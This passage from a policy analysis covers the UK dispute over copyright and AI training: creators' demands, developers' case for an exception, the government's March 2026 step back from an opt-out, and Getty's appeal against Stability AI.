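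- **Licences as the default.** Option 1, which would require a licence in all cases, had the support of 88% of the 10,112 people and organisations that answered the government's consultation through its online survey. They chose to take part, so the figure shows the strength of feeling among them and not public opinion as a whole.
- **A legal duty to disclose training data.** Phelan, in *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament with more than 10,000 signatures, asks for enough detail to let creators identify their own works, enforce their rights and negotiate licences.
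- **UK rules for models trained abroad.** The Music Publishers Association wants every AI service that operates in the UK to follow UK copyright rules, wherever its developer trained the model. The idea predates the Getty trial. As Complete Music Update (2024) reported, a group of MPs had already called for compliance with UK copyright law to be "a condition of market access".
- **Labels and credit.** The music publishers want companies to label AI-generated content and credit human creators. The Publishers Association also supports labelling, because of what its chief executive, Dan Conway, calls "an increasingly polluted online retail space".
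- **Protection for faces, voices and styles.** The Lords committee recommended new protection against unauthorised digital replicas of people and against harmful outputs "in the style of" a creator. This matters most to performers, whose faces and voices copyright does not protect. Protection for style would depart furthest from existing law.

Parliament could meet the first of these demands by leaving the law unchanged. Disclosure and the rule for foreign models would need new legislation, even if rights holders are right about current law.

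Several publishers' groups are now more worried about a research exception than about the opt-out the government used to favour. Conway told Publishers Weekly that exceptions for science and research could be "even more damaging". The University of Glasgow's CREATe centre had proposed letting developers copy works for all research and development before "market entry", with licensing required after that point. The News Media Association (NMA), which represents news publishers, told the Lords committee that this would remove the need for consent "at the very stage when rightsholders' leverage matters most", and that nobody had defined market entry.

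The worry about leverage is reasonable, because a developer with a finished model has less reason to negotiate over the works used to train it. An opt-out also gives owners a way to refuse, but a wider exception might not if it were drafted like the existing research exception in section 29A, which applies even if a contract forbids the copying.

The campaign came closest to changing the law in 2025. Baroness Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill that would have reinforced how existing copyright law applies to AI models and made developers reveal which copyright works they had used. More than 400 people from the creative industries signed a letter to the prime minister in support. Parliament did not adopt the amendments and instead required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report, which appeared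 in March 2026. Kidron's proposals were modest compared with the campaign's full demands, since they aimed mainly to make existing rights easier to use.

### Who gives permission and who gets paid

The sector is less united about how quickly the government should act. When the government dropped its preference for an opt-out, Newton-Rex said it was putting off a decision and that each day of delay set the country back. Anna Ganley, chief executive of the Society of Authors, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible impact" on authors if the government did not act soon. The Professional Publishers Association, whose members include magazine publishers, welcomed the government taking its time. The music publishers had said earlier that month they were not asking it to rush. Authors may have more to fear from delay than publishers, who can negotiate deals in the meantime.

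There is also disagreement over how to license. Under an individual licence, the owner of a work or an archive negotiates directly with the developer. This suits large rights holders, and the NMA's chief executive, Owen Meredith, wants AI firms to come to news publishers for licences. But an individual illustrator has almost no bargaining power and may never hear from a developer.

Under collective licensing, one body grants permission for many people's works and shares out the money. The Musicians' Union wants such schemes to protect individual artists, "not just major rights holders", according to Computer Weekly. Creators do lose some control, since a standard licence cannot reflect every artist's wishes.

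The NUJ wants both kinds of licence, with a simple opt-in that creators can later revoke. Revocation could stop a developer from using a work in future training. Its effect on a model already trained on the work is less clear, because developers cannot simply remove one photograph from the weights.

A rule requiring permission also leaves open whose permission is needed. A developer may be able to reach a deal with Getty without consulting the outside contributors who own much of its collection. Gould says the OpenAI agreement raises questions about the fair treatment of artists. When Getty announced its deal with Perplexity, one of its executives promised better attribution for contributors, which is welcome but would not in itself give them a share of the fee.

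The Lords committee noticed this problem and recommended that the government explore ways to ensure licence payments reach individual creators, including through existing collective licensing bodies. In *AI and copyright* (2026), a House of Commons letter dated 13 October, the Commons committee chair Dame Caroline Dinenage asked ministers what they were doing to support collective licensing for smaller and independent creators, and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.

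## AI developers' position: training should be lawful without individual licences

AI developers generally accept that a photographer should be able to sue if a model reproduces her photograph, but they argue that a company should not need her permission to train on it. Most want Parliament to create an exception that makes this clear.

The UK government's consultation received fewer responses from the technology sector than from opponents of this position. Three trade bodies make much of the case for it. techUK has almost 1,200 member companies, some of which are large rights holders. The Startup Coalition represents young companies, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA)'s members include many of the largest AI developers. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also made their own submissions.

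### What the ruling gave developers

Stability AI's general counsel, Christian Dowell, said the judgment "ultimately resolves the copyright concerns that were the core issue", according to Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*. That is too strong, because the claims still before the court did not include training. Stability itself said, in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), that Getty had dropped most of its copyright claims and "left only a subset of claims before the court".

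The ruling helps developers most on the status of model weights. Google (2025) had told a House of Commons committee in April that "there are no copies of the training content in the model itself". The judge reached the same conclusion about Stable Diffusion, adding that the copying done during its development "is of no relevance" to whether the weights are an infringing copy (quoted in Sookman, 2025). However, her conclusion concerned one model on the evidence in one case, so it was narrower than Google's claim about generative models in general.

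Companies with products already on sale in the UK also have reason for relief. Tobitt quotes Simon Barker of the law firm Freeths, who thought developers could take "some comfort" that training on large datasets would not in itself make them liable in the UK, as long as they do not store or reproduce the works. Only companies that train abroad can safely rely on this advice. The judgment also matters to British firms, because many build on models trained by others. A start-up that downloads such a model possesses the file in the course of business, so under Getty's interpretation it could have been liable alongside the developer if it had reason to believe the file was an infringing copy. That risk would return if Getty won its appeal.

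Companies that train in the UK gained nothing from the judgment. Paranavitane says in *What the Getty Images vs Stability AI decision means for tech leaders* that the judgment leaves developers in a legal grey area over using copyright works for training.

Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Getty's case failed partly because Stability had shown that it trained in the US, "in a lawful way", and that Britain needed rules under which start-ups would train at home (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Her account of the case is wrong on two points, since Stability never had to show where it trained and no court has found that the American training was lawful. But her broader point still holds, because under the High Court's ruling a developer is safer from UK copyright claims if it trains abroad.

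On his blog, the Sussex academic Andres Guadamuz points out an irony in the UK's narrow exception. It gives rights holders more protection on paper, but it is also the reason they cannot sue for direct infringement, since the training happens elsewhere. He suggests that a more generous exception would bring training back under the jurisdiction of British courts. But the same exception would make most of that training lawful, so rights holders could sue only developers who broke its conditions, for example by using pirated copies or ignoring an opt-out.

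### The argument for an exception

The developers' case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Copyright protects creative expression, and training extracts patterns from works without using their expression.
2. Training needs far more works than any company could license one by one.
3. Other leading economies let developers train without individual licences.
4. As long as UK law is restrictive or unclear, developers will train and invest abroad.
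5. The UK should therefore create an exception that covers commercial training.

#### Patterns and expression

Roxanne Carter, who works on copyright policy at Google, gave an example in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026). A model trained on text that repeatedly includes the words "peanut butter" learns that "butter" follows "peanut". It needs many other texts to learn about peanut allergies. No single text contributes much, and nobody owns the fact that the two words go together.

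Matthew Sinclair of the CCIA told the committee that copyright was never meant to police learning. When Viscount Colville pointed out that developers also make copies, Sinclair agreed and said this was why they needed an exception. He called the copying "non-expressive", meaning that the developer copies a work to analyse it and generally doesn't show the copy to anyone. This is a better argument than the comparison with a human reader because it starts from the fact that developers copy works and focuses on whether that copying does the kind of harm copyright exists to prevent.

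Microsoft's *Written evidence (AIC0012)* describes software that detects images of child exploitation. The company developed it by copying other people's photographs to make digital fingerprints of them. The evidence also mentions retailers that want to fine-tune a model on customer feedback. techUK's Antony Walker told the Lords that blurry photographs, useless to almost everyone, can help to train driverless cars.

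An image generator is a harder case, because its pictures can compete with photographers for work without copying any particular photograph. Sinclair answered that he reads copyrighted material all day and charges for work that depends on it, so earning money from what one has learned cannot be the test. Lord Knight objected that readers normally pay for their books and newspapers. Sinclair did not object to limiting an exception to works that the developer has accessed lawfully. That limit would deal with piracy but do little for a photographer whose pictures anyone can view for free.

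#### Billions of works

Microsoft estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained on data equivalent in volume to about 14.4 billion news articles, and Meta's Llama 4 on the equivalent of about 60 billion. The entire archive of the New York Times has around 13 million articles, so matching those volumes would take about 1,100 such archives for GPT-4 and 4,600 for Llama 4.

Many works, such as anonymous comments on websites, also have no owner a developer could find. Most twentieth-century books are still in copyright, but Microsoft says they are out of print and often have no clear route to a licence. There is no register of copyright works to check. Sinclair also said that the value of any individual item among billions of web pages is "in effect, zero". The committee's chair said other witnesses had disputed this.

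Viscount Colville, who works in television, was unconvinced, saying that clearing rights is complicated there too but broadcasters have to do it. The comparison does not hold at this scale, since a programme may use a few hundred works and a language model uses billions. Microsoft's figures make licensing every work individually look unworkable.

Developers differ on collective licensing, and the numbers alone don't show which side is right. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) says the government should not encourage collective licences. OpenAI objects to any requirement to get permission first, which it says would slow development and limit access to data. Carter thought that voluntary schemes that pool the works of smaller creators "could be very useful".

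#### Work that goes abroad

OpenUK (2025), which represents people working on open-source technology, calls the UK "out of step" with the United States and Singapore, and complains that a government review recommended more certainty back in 2011. Sinclair told the Communications and Digital Committee that every major economy had reached the outcome he wanted. His claim overlooks large differences, since the EU lets commercial rights holders opt out and American courts are still deciding how far fair use extends.

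Developers say the UK will lose investment if its rules differ from those of other countries. techUK (2026) warns that the UK could become an "AI taker", a market for models that other countries build, rather than an "AI maker". The think tank Onward's *Permission to Learn* similarly notes that none of the best-known large language models are trained in the UK.

Estimates of the stakes vary widely:

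- Sinclair cited a study commissioned by the CCIA, which found that an exception was worth 20% to 40% of expected AI investment in the UK, or about £1 billion to £2 billion a year.
- Walker and Verseckaite (2025), in *AI, creativity, and copyright*, cite research by UK Day One, a policy group, which put the gain from a broad exception at £22.16 billion over five years. The same research put the loss from a licensing-only rule at £29.9 billion or more.

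Neither estimate is safe to rely on. An interested party paid for the study behind the first, and both depend on guesses about where companies would go under laws that do not exist yet. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* calls the economic effect of the current law "uncertain". Google also announced a £5 billion investment in the UK without waiting for an exception, although Carter said the copyright framework was still "a top consideration".

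To deal with training abroad, rights holders would instead apply UK rules to every model offered in the UK. Developers strongly oppose this. OpenAI says it would infringe other countries' sovereignty, and asks whom a company should pay if it trains in Japan on a work that has one owner there and another in the UK. This is a fair question, but OpenAI is wrong to suggest that such problems are unprecedented. Section 27 of the CDPA already requires courts to consider whether making an article abroad would have infringed copyright if it had been made in the UK.

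### Researchers and libraries

Some supporters of a wider exception do not build commercial models. The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE, 2025) prefers Option 2, the broad exception without an opt-out. It argues that a comparatively small economy with no head start in AI can make progress only through open and cooperative research. It also says that existing exceptions already permit training, yet calls the legal framework uncertain. If existing exceptions do permit training, a new one would mainly provide reassurance.

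The Internet Archive (2025), an American digital library, calls the UK's research exception burdensome and says that British universities and libraries might be unable to join many international projects unless the law changes. Ali pointed out that university spin-outs cannot rely on that exception once they try to turn their research into a business.

Some of these groups want something different from what OpenAI wants. Music librarians complain in IAML (UK & Irl)'s *IPO Consultation Copyright and AI IAML UK Irl response* that the government conflated data mining, which is much older than generative AI, with training generative models. They think copyright should be concerned with how similar two works are, which would shift attention from training to outputs. The University of Edinburgh's *Post-mortem* (2025) finds none of the four options adequate for data mining and AI training. The academics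 at CREATe, whose "market entry" proposal alarmed news publishers, reject an opt-out, as OpenAI does, but want opt-in to remain the default.

These distinctions weaken the case for a single broad exception. A historian searching old newspapers for trends and a company training an image generator both make copies, but only the company's product is likely to compete with the works it copied. Parliament could create an exception for research like the historian's without deciding whether to allow commercial AI training.

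### With or without an opt-out

OpenAI is the clearest advocate of Option 2. Its main objection to Option 3 is that easy opt-outs may make most copyrighted data unavailable, leaving advanced training to the wealthiest companies with the most data of their own. Developers would then be roughly where they are under current law, but with new disclosure duties. OpenAI adds that companies often adjust their models, so they would have to check for new opt-outs before every training run.

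If most owners would refuse when refusing is easy, as this argument implies, then Option 2 works by overriding what most owners want. That may still be the right policy, as it is for quotation and other uses that copyright law permits against an owner's wishes, but OpenAI needs to show that the public benefit justifies it.

The company does not want an exception without limits. It proposes three conditions:

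- Developers should use lawfully obtained copies.
- They should not distribute those copies or use them for anything else.
- They should take reasonable measures to stop their models from producing infringing outputs.

It also supports a separate law against unauthorised digital replicas of artists' faces and voices, which the Lords committee wants too. The conditions address piracy and near-identical copies, but they would not help an illustrator who objects to any training on their work.

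Google accepts an opt-out. It told MPs that Option 2 would be the most competitive choice but that rights holders should have "choice and control", and it asked for Option 3 with a further exception for commercial research. Its letter mentions an opt-out only for the general exception, so much would depend on what counts as research. British publishers' groups already fear a research exception more than the opt-out model.

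techUK has moved in emphasis. In February 2025, Walker and Verseckaite said Option 2 would give the UK the strongest advantage and described Option 3 as "the very minimum needed to remain competitive". By December, Walker was defending Option 3 before the Lords as a way to create a market. His reasoning was that the exception would bring training to the UK, the opt-out would let owners mark the works they wanted payment for, and the two sides could then negotiate. He thought that critics had dismissed the proposal too quickly. Paul Keller of the Open Future Foundation, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, had supported Option 3 from the start. In Keller (2025), in *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, he calls the EU's similar approach a "sensible balance".

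Microsoft's position is legally close to Option 2. The company says authors should have a say in whether developers train on their work, and it would allow opt-outs only from the training of generative models. But it wants only the exception written into law, with opt-outs left to technical standards that the industry develops and follows voluntarily. If a developer ignored an opt-out, the copyright owner might then have no claim.

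### Who can afford a licence

Licensing rules would affect large and small developers differently. Ali told the Communications and Digital Committee that existing deals are mostly between large publishers and large AI companies, for undisclosed sums that British start-ups cannot match. She said some start-ups had approached smaller rights holders instead but got no reply, because those owners were holding out for a deal with a big developer.

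OpenAI makes the same argument on its own behalf, describing itself as a "medium-sized" challenger to the largest technology companies, which have huge stores of data and own game studios and television businesses. That description is hard to take seriously in a document that also mentions OpenAI's part in a $500 billion infrastructure project. But the worry about competition is sound, because a company that can pay for every licence may be comfortable with a rule that stops its smaller rivals from training.

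Guy Gadney runs Charismatic.ai, a small British company that makes storytelling software, and has spent decades negotiating licences as a buyer. When he worked for Penguin Books in the 1990s, he was quoted about £250,000 for the rights to ten 30-second music clips. More recently, it took him over a year to get a licence to adapt a John Wyndham novel as a video game. Yet Gadney told the Communications and Digital Committee that anyone who uses copyright material commercially should, morally, pay for it. He would welcome a British language model trained on properly sourced and paid-for data, but he objects to slow and expensive licensing.

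An exception would reduce the advantage of large firms without removing it. A start-up could train on the open web, but it still could not buy the private archives that Google and Microsoft can afford.

### Why developers buy licences anyway

The most damaging objection to the developers' case is that AI companies already license some works. Walker told the Lords of a list of 36 significant licensing deals between AI companies and rights holders in a single year. Rights holders ask why companies that can pay for some of the works they use cannot pay for the rest.

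Carter replied that Google does not think it needs a licence to train but does buy licences "for access". On this view, a developer pays for material it could not otherwise get, and needs no permission for what anyone can read on the open web. Microsoft's agreement with the publisher Informa gives it training content it could not otherwise reach, and OpenAI has a deal for more than a century of archives from TIME magazine. Other licences cover what a product shows to its users. Microsoft pays Reuters and the Financial Times for news in its Copilot Daily service because the outputs may reuse the publishers' expression.

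Most known deals fit this explanation, including Getty's agreements with Perplexity and OpenAI to display its pictures. It doesn't fit web pages whose owners have opted out of training, which Google and Microsoft both list among the things worth paying for. Many of these pages are still open to any visitor, so a developer that pays to train on one is buying permission, as rights holders say it should.

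Developers will pay for permission when they believe an owner is entitled to refuse. Carter and Walker both predict that an exception would lead to more deals, because companies would know what they were paying for and would do more of their training in the UK. They can point to the United States, where most of the large deals have been made under comparatively permissive rules. But American developers signed those deals while courts were still deciding whether unlicensed training was lawful, and some may have paid to avoid a lawsuit. A clear exception in UK law would remove that reason to pay, and without an enforceable opt-out, owners of freely accessible works would have little left to sell.

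## The government's position: from an opt-out exception to no preferred option

Since 2022 the UK government has proposed two copyright exceptions for commercial AI training and dropped its support for both. The law on training has not changed in that time. In March 2026 ministers said they no longer had a preferred option and promised further work instead, at least part of which is late.

### From the 2022 plan to Option 3

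The first proposal, made by the Conservative government in June 2022, would have let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, for commercial purposes as well as research. Owners could not have opted out. This was close to what is now Option 2. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected, and in February 2023 a minister told MPs that the plan would not go ahead. The Intellectual Property Office, the government's copyright agency, then asked the two sides to agree a voluntary code of practice, but they could not.

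The Labour government elected in July 2024 tried a compromise. Its consultation set three objectives: owners should control and be able to charge for the use of their work, developers should have easy and lawful access to large amounts of material, and everyone should know more about what models are trained on. The government thought Option 3 could meet all three by combining an exception to give developers access, an opt-out to give owners control, and new disclosure rules to provide transparency. Option 3 would also have brought UK law closer to EU law.

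The government said it would go ahead only if it was confident that Option 3 would meet these objectives. But it had stated its preference for Option 3 before asking for views, and much of the consultation became about whether respondents supported or opposed that option.

### The fight over the data bill

When the consultation opened, Parliament was already considering a wide-ranging bill on the use of data, which gave opponents of Option 3 a chance to legislate before the government had decided.

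The House of Lords voted several times for versions of Baroness Kidron's disclosure amendments, but the House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed them each time. A bill can go back and forth between the houses, a process known as ping-pong, until one gives way, usually the unelected Lords. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) traces the dispute to the backlash against the government's stated preference for an opt-out.

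The Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee had also sided with the creative industries. In its April 2025 report on film and high-end television, it urged the government to abandon Option 3 and require developers to license works before training on them.

The two houses eventually agreed that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 would require an economic assessment and a report, preceded by an interim statement. According to Wiggin's *AI and copyright government publishes progress statement following consultation*, the assessment had to cover the effects on individuals and small businesses as both copyright owners and AI developers.

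None of this required ministers to change copyright law. The compromise gave them nine more months, but it also gave campaigners a date by which the government had to explain its position publicly.

The government issued its interim statement on 15 December 2025. In UK Parliament's *Statement on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said the government wanted to keep the country "at the cutting edge of science and technology" while continuing to support the creative industries. The government did not explain what that meant for Option 3 until the following March.

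### What the consultation can tell us

The government received 11,520 responses, 1,410 of them by email and the rest through an online survey. The UK government gave these results in March 2026:

| Option | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| 0: no change | 10% |
| 1: licences required in all cases | 81% |
| 2: broad exception, no opt-out | "Very low", and less than Option 3 |
| 3: broad exception with opt-out | 3% |

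The UK government's December update gave a figure of 88% for Option 1, but that covered only the online survey. The later figure of 81% also includes preferences that officials found in the emails. The drop suggests that the emails were less one-sided, or that many did not name an option.

These figures are not a representative measure of opinion, because the respondents chose themselves and rights holders had run what the National Law Review calls a "well-coordinated campaign" against any change that would allow training without permission. Campaigners circulated template letters and survey answers. Many people submitted these, sometimes with their own additions, and officials recorded each one as a separate response. A response from a trade body representing hundreds of technology companies counted the same as one from a single illustrator. The government also thought that the researchers,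 museums and other users of AI who replied might not represent all the sectors that use the technology.

A template letter still has some value as evidence, because its sender has taken a side. The longer responses contain practical objections that any new law would have to meet. But neither kind of response can show whether an exception would attract investment or reduce licensing income. The responses did show that most of the people the opt-out was supposed to protect did not want it, which mattered because the opt-out was proposed as a compromise.

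Many supporters of Option 1 were content with the law and wanted help enforcing it, above all through disclosure of training data. Few asked Parliament to narrow the existing exceptions, so the option's 81% share should not be read as a demand for much stricter copyright law. The combined share for Options 0 and 1 is more useful, and it shows that about nine in ten responses favoured an option with no new exception.

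### Why Option 3 fell

Option 3 faced opposition, and the UK government also could not work out what the proposal would do, because the effects depended on how many copyright owners opted out.

If opting out was easy and most owners did it, developers would need licences much as they do today. If it was difficult, developers could still use many works without a licence, especially those of individuals and small firms that lack the time or knowledge to reserve their rights. The result would then resemble Option 2.

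Several large developers expected the first outcome and many creators expected the second, so both groups thought they would lose under Option 3 and opposed it. The government could not say which group's prediction was right.

The proposal had some support. The Law Society thought a clearly defined exception with an opt-out could meet the government's objectives. RELX, which has an interest on both sides because it publishes journals and sells data analysis tools, agreed, provided there were "the right safeguards".

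The British Copyright Council also objected on legal grounds. International treaties allow exceptions to copyright only in certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. The council told the government that Options 2 and 3 would fail every part of this test. That is a bold claim, since the EU, Japan and Singapore all have data mining exceptions and belong to at least some of the same treaties. But the test would matter if an exception let developers take works that already had a functioning licensing market.

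### What the March 2026 report decides

The government published its report and impact assessment on 18 March 2026. Its main decisions were about what it would not do for the time being:

- It no longer prefers a broad exception with an opt-out.
- It will not take forward Option 2.
- It will not change copyright law for AI systems developed abroad.
- It will not intervene in the market for licences.

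In UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), a statement issued the same day, Kendall said the government "no longer has a preferred option". She also said that the UK must be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" and that people should be paid fairly for their work.

Rights holders had wanted more. Earlier in 2026, a parliamentary committee had asked Kendall whether she would follow Australia, which announced in October 2025 that it would not introduce a data mining exception. The March report contains no such promise. The law firm Osborne Clarke concluded that "all options remain on the table", which is right as policy, although reviving Option 3 would now embarrass the government.

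The government's firmest proposal for changing the law concerns what AI produces, not how it is trained. Since 1988, UK copyright has protected works that a computer generates without a human author. The government proposes to end this protection for material made wholly by AI, while keeping copyright for works that people create with AI's help. This would affect anyone who sells purely AI-generated pictures, but it would not help a photographer whose work was used to train AI.

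In the report, the government promises more work on most other subjects. It intends to develop best practice on disclosing training data and labelling AI-generated content, and to keep technical standards under review. It has left open whether it will legislate on any of this.

The government gave several reasons for waiting. Its impact assessment had found the economic effects of reform uncertain. The government did not know how much investment a new exception would bring or how it would affect licence sales. Foreign law was also unsettled, with more than 70 copyright cases reportedly begun in American courts and questions about the EU's exception pending before its Court of Justice. The government also said there was no consensus on how to meet its objectives.

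The lack of evidence and the pending cases are reasonable grounds for delay, but the lack of consensus is a weak reason. The government consulted because the two sides disagreed, and more time is unlikely to bring them together. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the report as "essentially a pause and reset". Squire Patton Boggs' *UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) is more critical, likening it to "the sound of a can being kicked down the road".

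### Getty and models trained abroad

In the March report, the UK government also responded to the Getty ruling. It said the judgment had given "greater clarity" about models trained abroad, and that the courts should be left to deal with the question because Getty was appealing. It accepted that the outcome might differ for a model that contained somebody's work, although rights holders would find this hard to prove.

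In the consultation, the government had said it would consider how to create a level playing field between models trained in the UK and elsewhere. Some rights holders asked Parliament to extend copyright law to imported models. Many preferred a regulatory condition for entering the UK market, similar to the one in the EU's AI Act, so that a company could not avoid the rules by training in a permissive country.

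The government declined to change copyright law in this way "at this time", mainly because it feared the UK would lose access to the models. Some developers might buy licences, but others might withdraw their models from the UK, release them later or remove features. That would hurt British start-ups that build on foreign models and the many people and businesses that use those models. The government admitted that these effects were uncertain.

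This fear is plausible for a medium-sized market like the UK. But acting on it means accepting stricter rules for companies that train in the UK than for competitors that train abroad, an imbalance the consultation had hoped to correct.

The Court of Appeal heard Getty's case in November 2026. If Getty wins, the ruling could impose a restriction that the government chose not to introduce, at least on models that people download in the UK. Ministers would then have to decide whether to accept it or ask Parliament to reverse it. If Getty loses, they will still have to choose between the options for training in the UK.

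The government has made a similar argument about AI regulation in general. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026), Jonathan Reynolds said in December 2026 that restrictions imposed by Britain alone could limit its access to advanced models. He was talking about a dedicated AI law, not copyright, but the same reasoning counts against a strict rule for imported models.

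### A narrower exception

The most popular alternative to the four options was an exception limited to certain uses. Emily Hudson of the University of Oxford and James Parish of King's College London suggested reforms that would support "the genuine advancement of human knowledge" rather than look-alike essays and images. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life science companies, wanted researchers to be free to analyse information they had lawfully acquired, whether a person or a machine read it.

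The UK government outlined two possible versions of a copyright exception. One would let a company copy papers to train a tool that helps discover medicines, but not songs to train a model that produces competing songs. The other could cover uses in the public interest, such as software that finds harmful material online. Both would require lawful access to the works, and the government suggested making clear that pirated copies do not qualify.

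Such an exception would do little for the developers of general-purpose models, who would probably keep training them in the United States. The government expected it to benefit mainly smaller British firms, individual developers and users of their tools. This aim is more modest and more realistic than attracting the largest AI companies.

The effect of a research exception would depend largely on where the law drew the line between research and other uses. A company could fine-tune a general-purpose model on scientific papers for research and later want to sell it as a writing assistant, and the law would have to specify whether it then needed licences. RELX had already asked for guidance on a similar problem under the existing research exception. This uncertainty helps explain publishers' fears about a research exception, since they sell material for research, among other uses.

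The government also considered a broad exception with compulsory payment. Developers could train on any work they could lawfully access, and owners could not refuse but would be paid through a levy or statutory licence. India was consulting on such a scheme in early 2026. The scheme would spare developers billions of negotiations and give creators some income, but somebody would have to set a price that both sides considered fair. Many companies on both sides also prefer exclusive deals. The idea had less support in the consultation than a focused exception, and it would not satisfy creators who want the right to refuse.

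### Parliament asks for a deadline

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report twelve days before the government's. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* says the committee blamed mixed public messages and the long consultation for undermining trust and delaying licensing and investment. The committee asked the government to publish a final decision within a year and, in the meantime, to say clearly that it would not introduce an exception with an opt-out.

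Kendall justified taking time by citing the committee, which she correctly said did not expect an instant solution. But the committee had proposed a deadline, and her statement set none for the main decision.

The committee published the government's reply in May 2026. According to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), the government referred back to its March announcement and the areas of future work set out there. This did little to address the committee's main complaint, which was delay.

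The Commons committee that covers culture has continued to press the government under its chair, Dame Caroline Dinenage, a former culture minister. In *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), an interview for ALCS, a society that collects payments for writers, she described her committee's role as holding "the Government's feet to the fire". Her letter of 13 October asked about each of the government's promises.

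### What has happened since March

Kendall had announced four areas of work and given dates for two of them. The August entries below come from the government's reply to Phelan's petition, and the October entries come from Dinenage's letter, which the House of Commons published.

| Promise in March 2026 | Position later in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A consultation on digital replicas, in the summer | In October, Dinenage asked when it would begin |
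| A taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn | In October, Dinenage asked whether the report was still on schedule |
| A review of how creators can control their work online, including disclosure by developers; no date | Under way in August; unpublished in October |
| A working group on licensing for independent and smaller creative organisations; no date | In August, the government said it was setting the group up |

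Kendall also mentioned the Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace for digitised cultural material. A pilot with public institutions had already begun. The exchange could make more licensed data available, but it does not deal with works that developers have already copied from the web.

In the August reply, ministers said they were still considering a legal duty to disclose training data. They wanted to know what information creators would find useful, what developers could reasonably provide, and how disclosure would help with licensing and enforcement. They did not reject the petition's proposal, but gave no date for a decision. They also repeated that the government would not change copyright law until it was confident that reform would work for the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy.

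By then it had become harder to tell who was in charge. The government had reorganised its departments, and responsibility for AI appeared in at least three places:

- The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade answered the petition.
- The Cabinet Office housed the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* drew attention in its headline to what his appointment had left out.
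- The enlarged culture department had a team called "Creative Industries and AI", according to its interim management structure from September.

In her letter, Dinenage asked the government to clarify by 30 October who is responsible.

Narayan had written to another Commons committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but the letter (Narayan, 2026) was about AI regulation and security and did not mention copyright.

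Performers have lost patience over digital replicas in particular. On 30 November, the actors' union Equity published an open letter calling for "personality rights" against unauthorised AI copies of people. Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) reports that the signatories include Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett and Ian McKellen. The letter, addressed to the culture secretary Lisa Nandy, also accused AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works" for training, according to The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026).

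New personality rights might be easier to agree on than a rule for training, because OpenAI and the Lords committee both support some protection against unauthorised replicas. Ministers therefore can't blame the missed summer date on a deadlock between the creative industries and AI developers.

### Who gains from the delay?

The best argument for waiting is that a mistaken exception would be hard to undo. Developers could train on millions of works while it was in force, and repealing it would not remove what the finished models had learned. If the government leaves the law alone for now, it can still create an exception later.

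Foreign law also gives the government a reason to wait. American courts are still deciding how much AI training fair use permits. If Britain had tried to match the American rules as developers described them in 2025, its law could have ended up more permissive than America's. The EU's rules may change too. Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* notes that the European Commission has begun to review the directive containing the EU's data mining exceptions.

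The market for licences is growing without a change in the law. The Independent Publishers Guild told the UK government that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it, a surprisingly high share for a sector of mostly small firms.

Rights holders reply that waiting helps developers, who keep training abroad. The Society of Authors told the consultation that the government's proposals were themselves creating uncertainty and damaging the licensing market. The government could have dealt with much of this problem in March by ruling out Option 3 instead of only dropping it as the preferred option.

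Developers say that waiting helps rights holders, because the existing law stays in force and most creators are happy with it. The IP Federation, which represents companies with large patent and research interests, urged ministers to adopt Option 3 "without delay". The Startup Coalition argued that developers would train on British works whatever Parliament did, and that the UK would miss the economic benefits. DLA Piper (2026) found that people on all sides wanted legal certainty, though they want very different laws.

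Both complaints have some truth in them. Small British developers and individual creators have the most to lose from a long wait, because they often lack the ways of coping that large companies on both sides have. The Creators' Rights Alliance told the government that few licensing deals had benefited individual creators, and that any payments would be very small. The working group meant to help creators was still being set up five months after Kendall announced it.

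## Is a model trained abroad an infringing import?

The government has left the question of imported AI models to the courts, and the Court of Appeal is now considering it. The parties agree that Stability trained Stable Diffusion abroad on at least some of Getty's photographs, and Getty does not allege that the weights contain any of them. The parties dispute whether section 27(3) of the CDPA still makes the weights an "infringing copy".

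### Permission to appeal

In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, six weeks after ruling against it. She thought the appeal had a real prospect of success, which in English procedure means only that its chances are more than fanciful. She also saw other compelling reasons for the appeal to be heard, because no court had considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model and the answer could affect software in general.

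She did not accept that all of Getty's grounds had a real prospect of success, but she saw no reason to "salami-slice" them, so she let them all go forward. Her decision is therefore weak evidence about who will win.

The judge refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. Two of its three main grounds challenged her findings of fact about what had happened in the UK. The third concerned the average consumer. Stability argued, among other things, that someone who throws away a watermarked picture isn't looking at the watermark as a consumer. The judge replied that there had been no evidence for this at trial. Popple and Acton note that Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission, but might prefer not to risk a higher court's ruling on trade marks in AI images.

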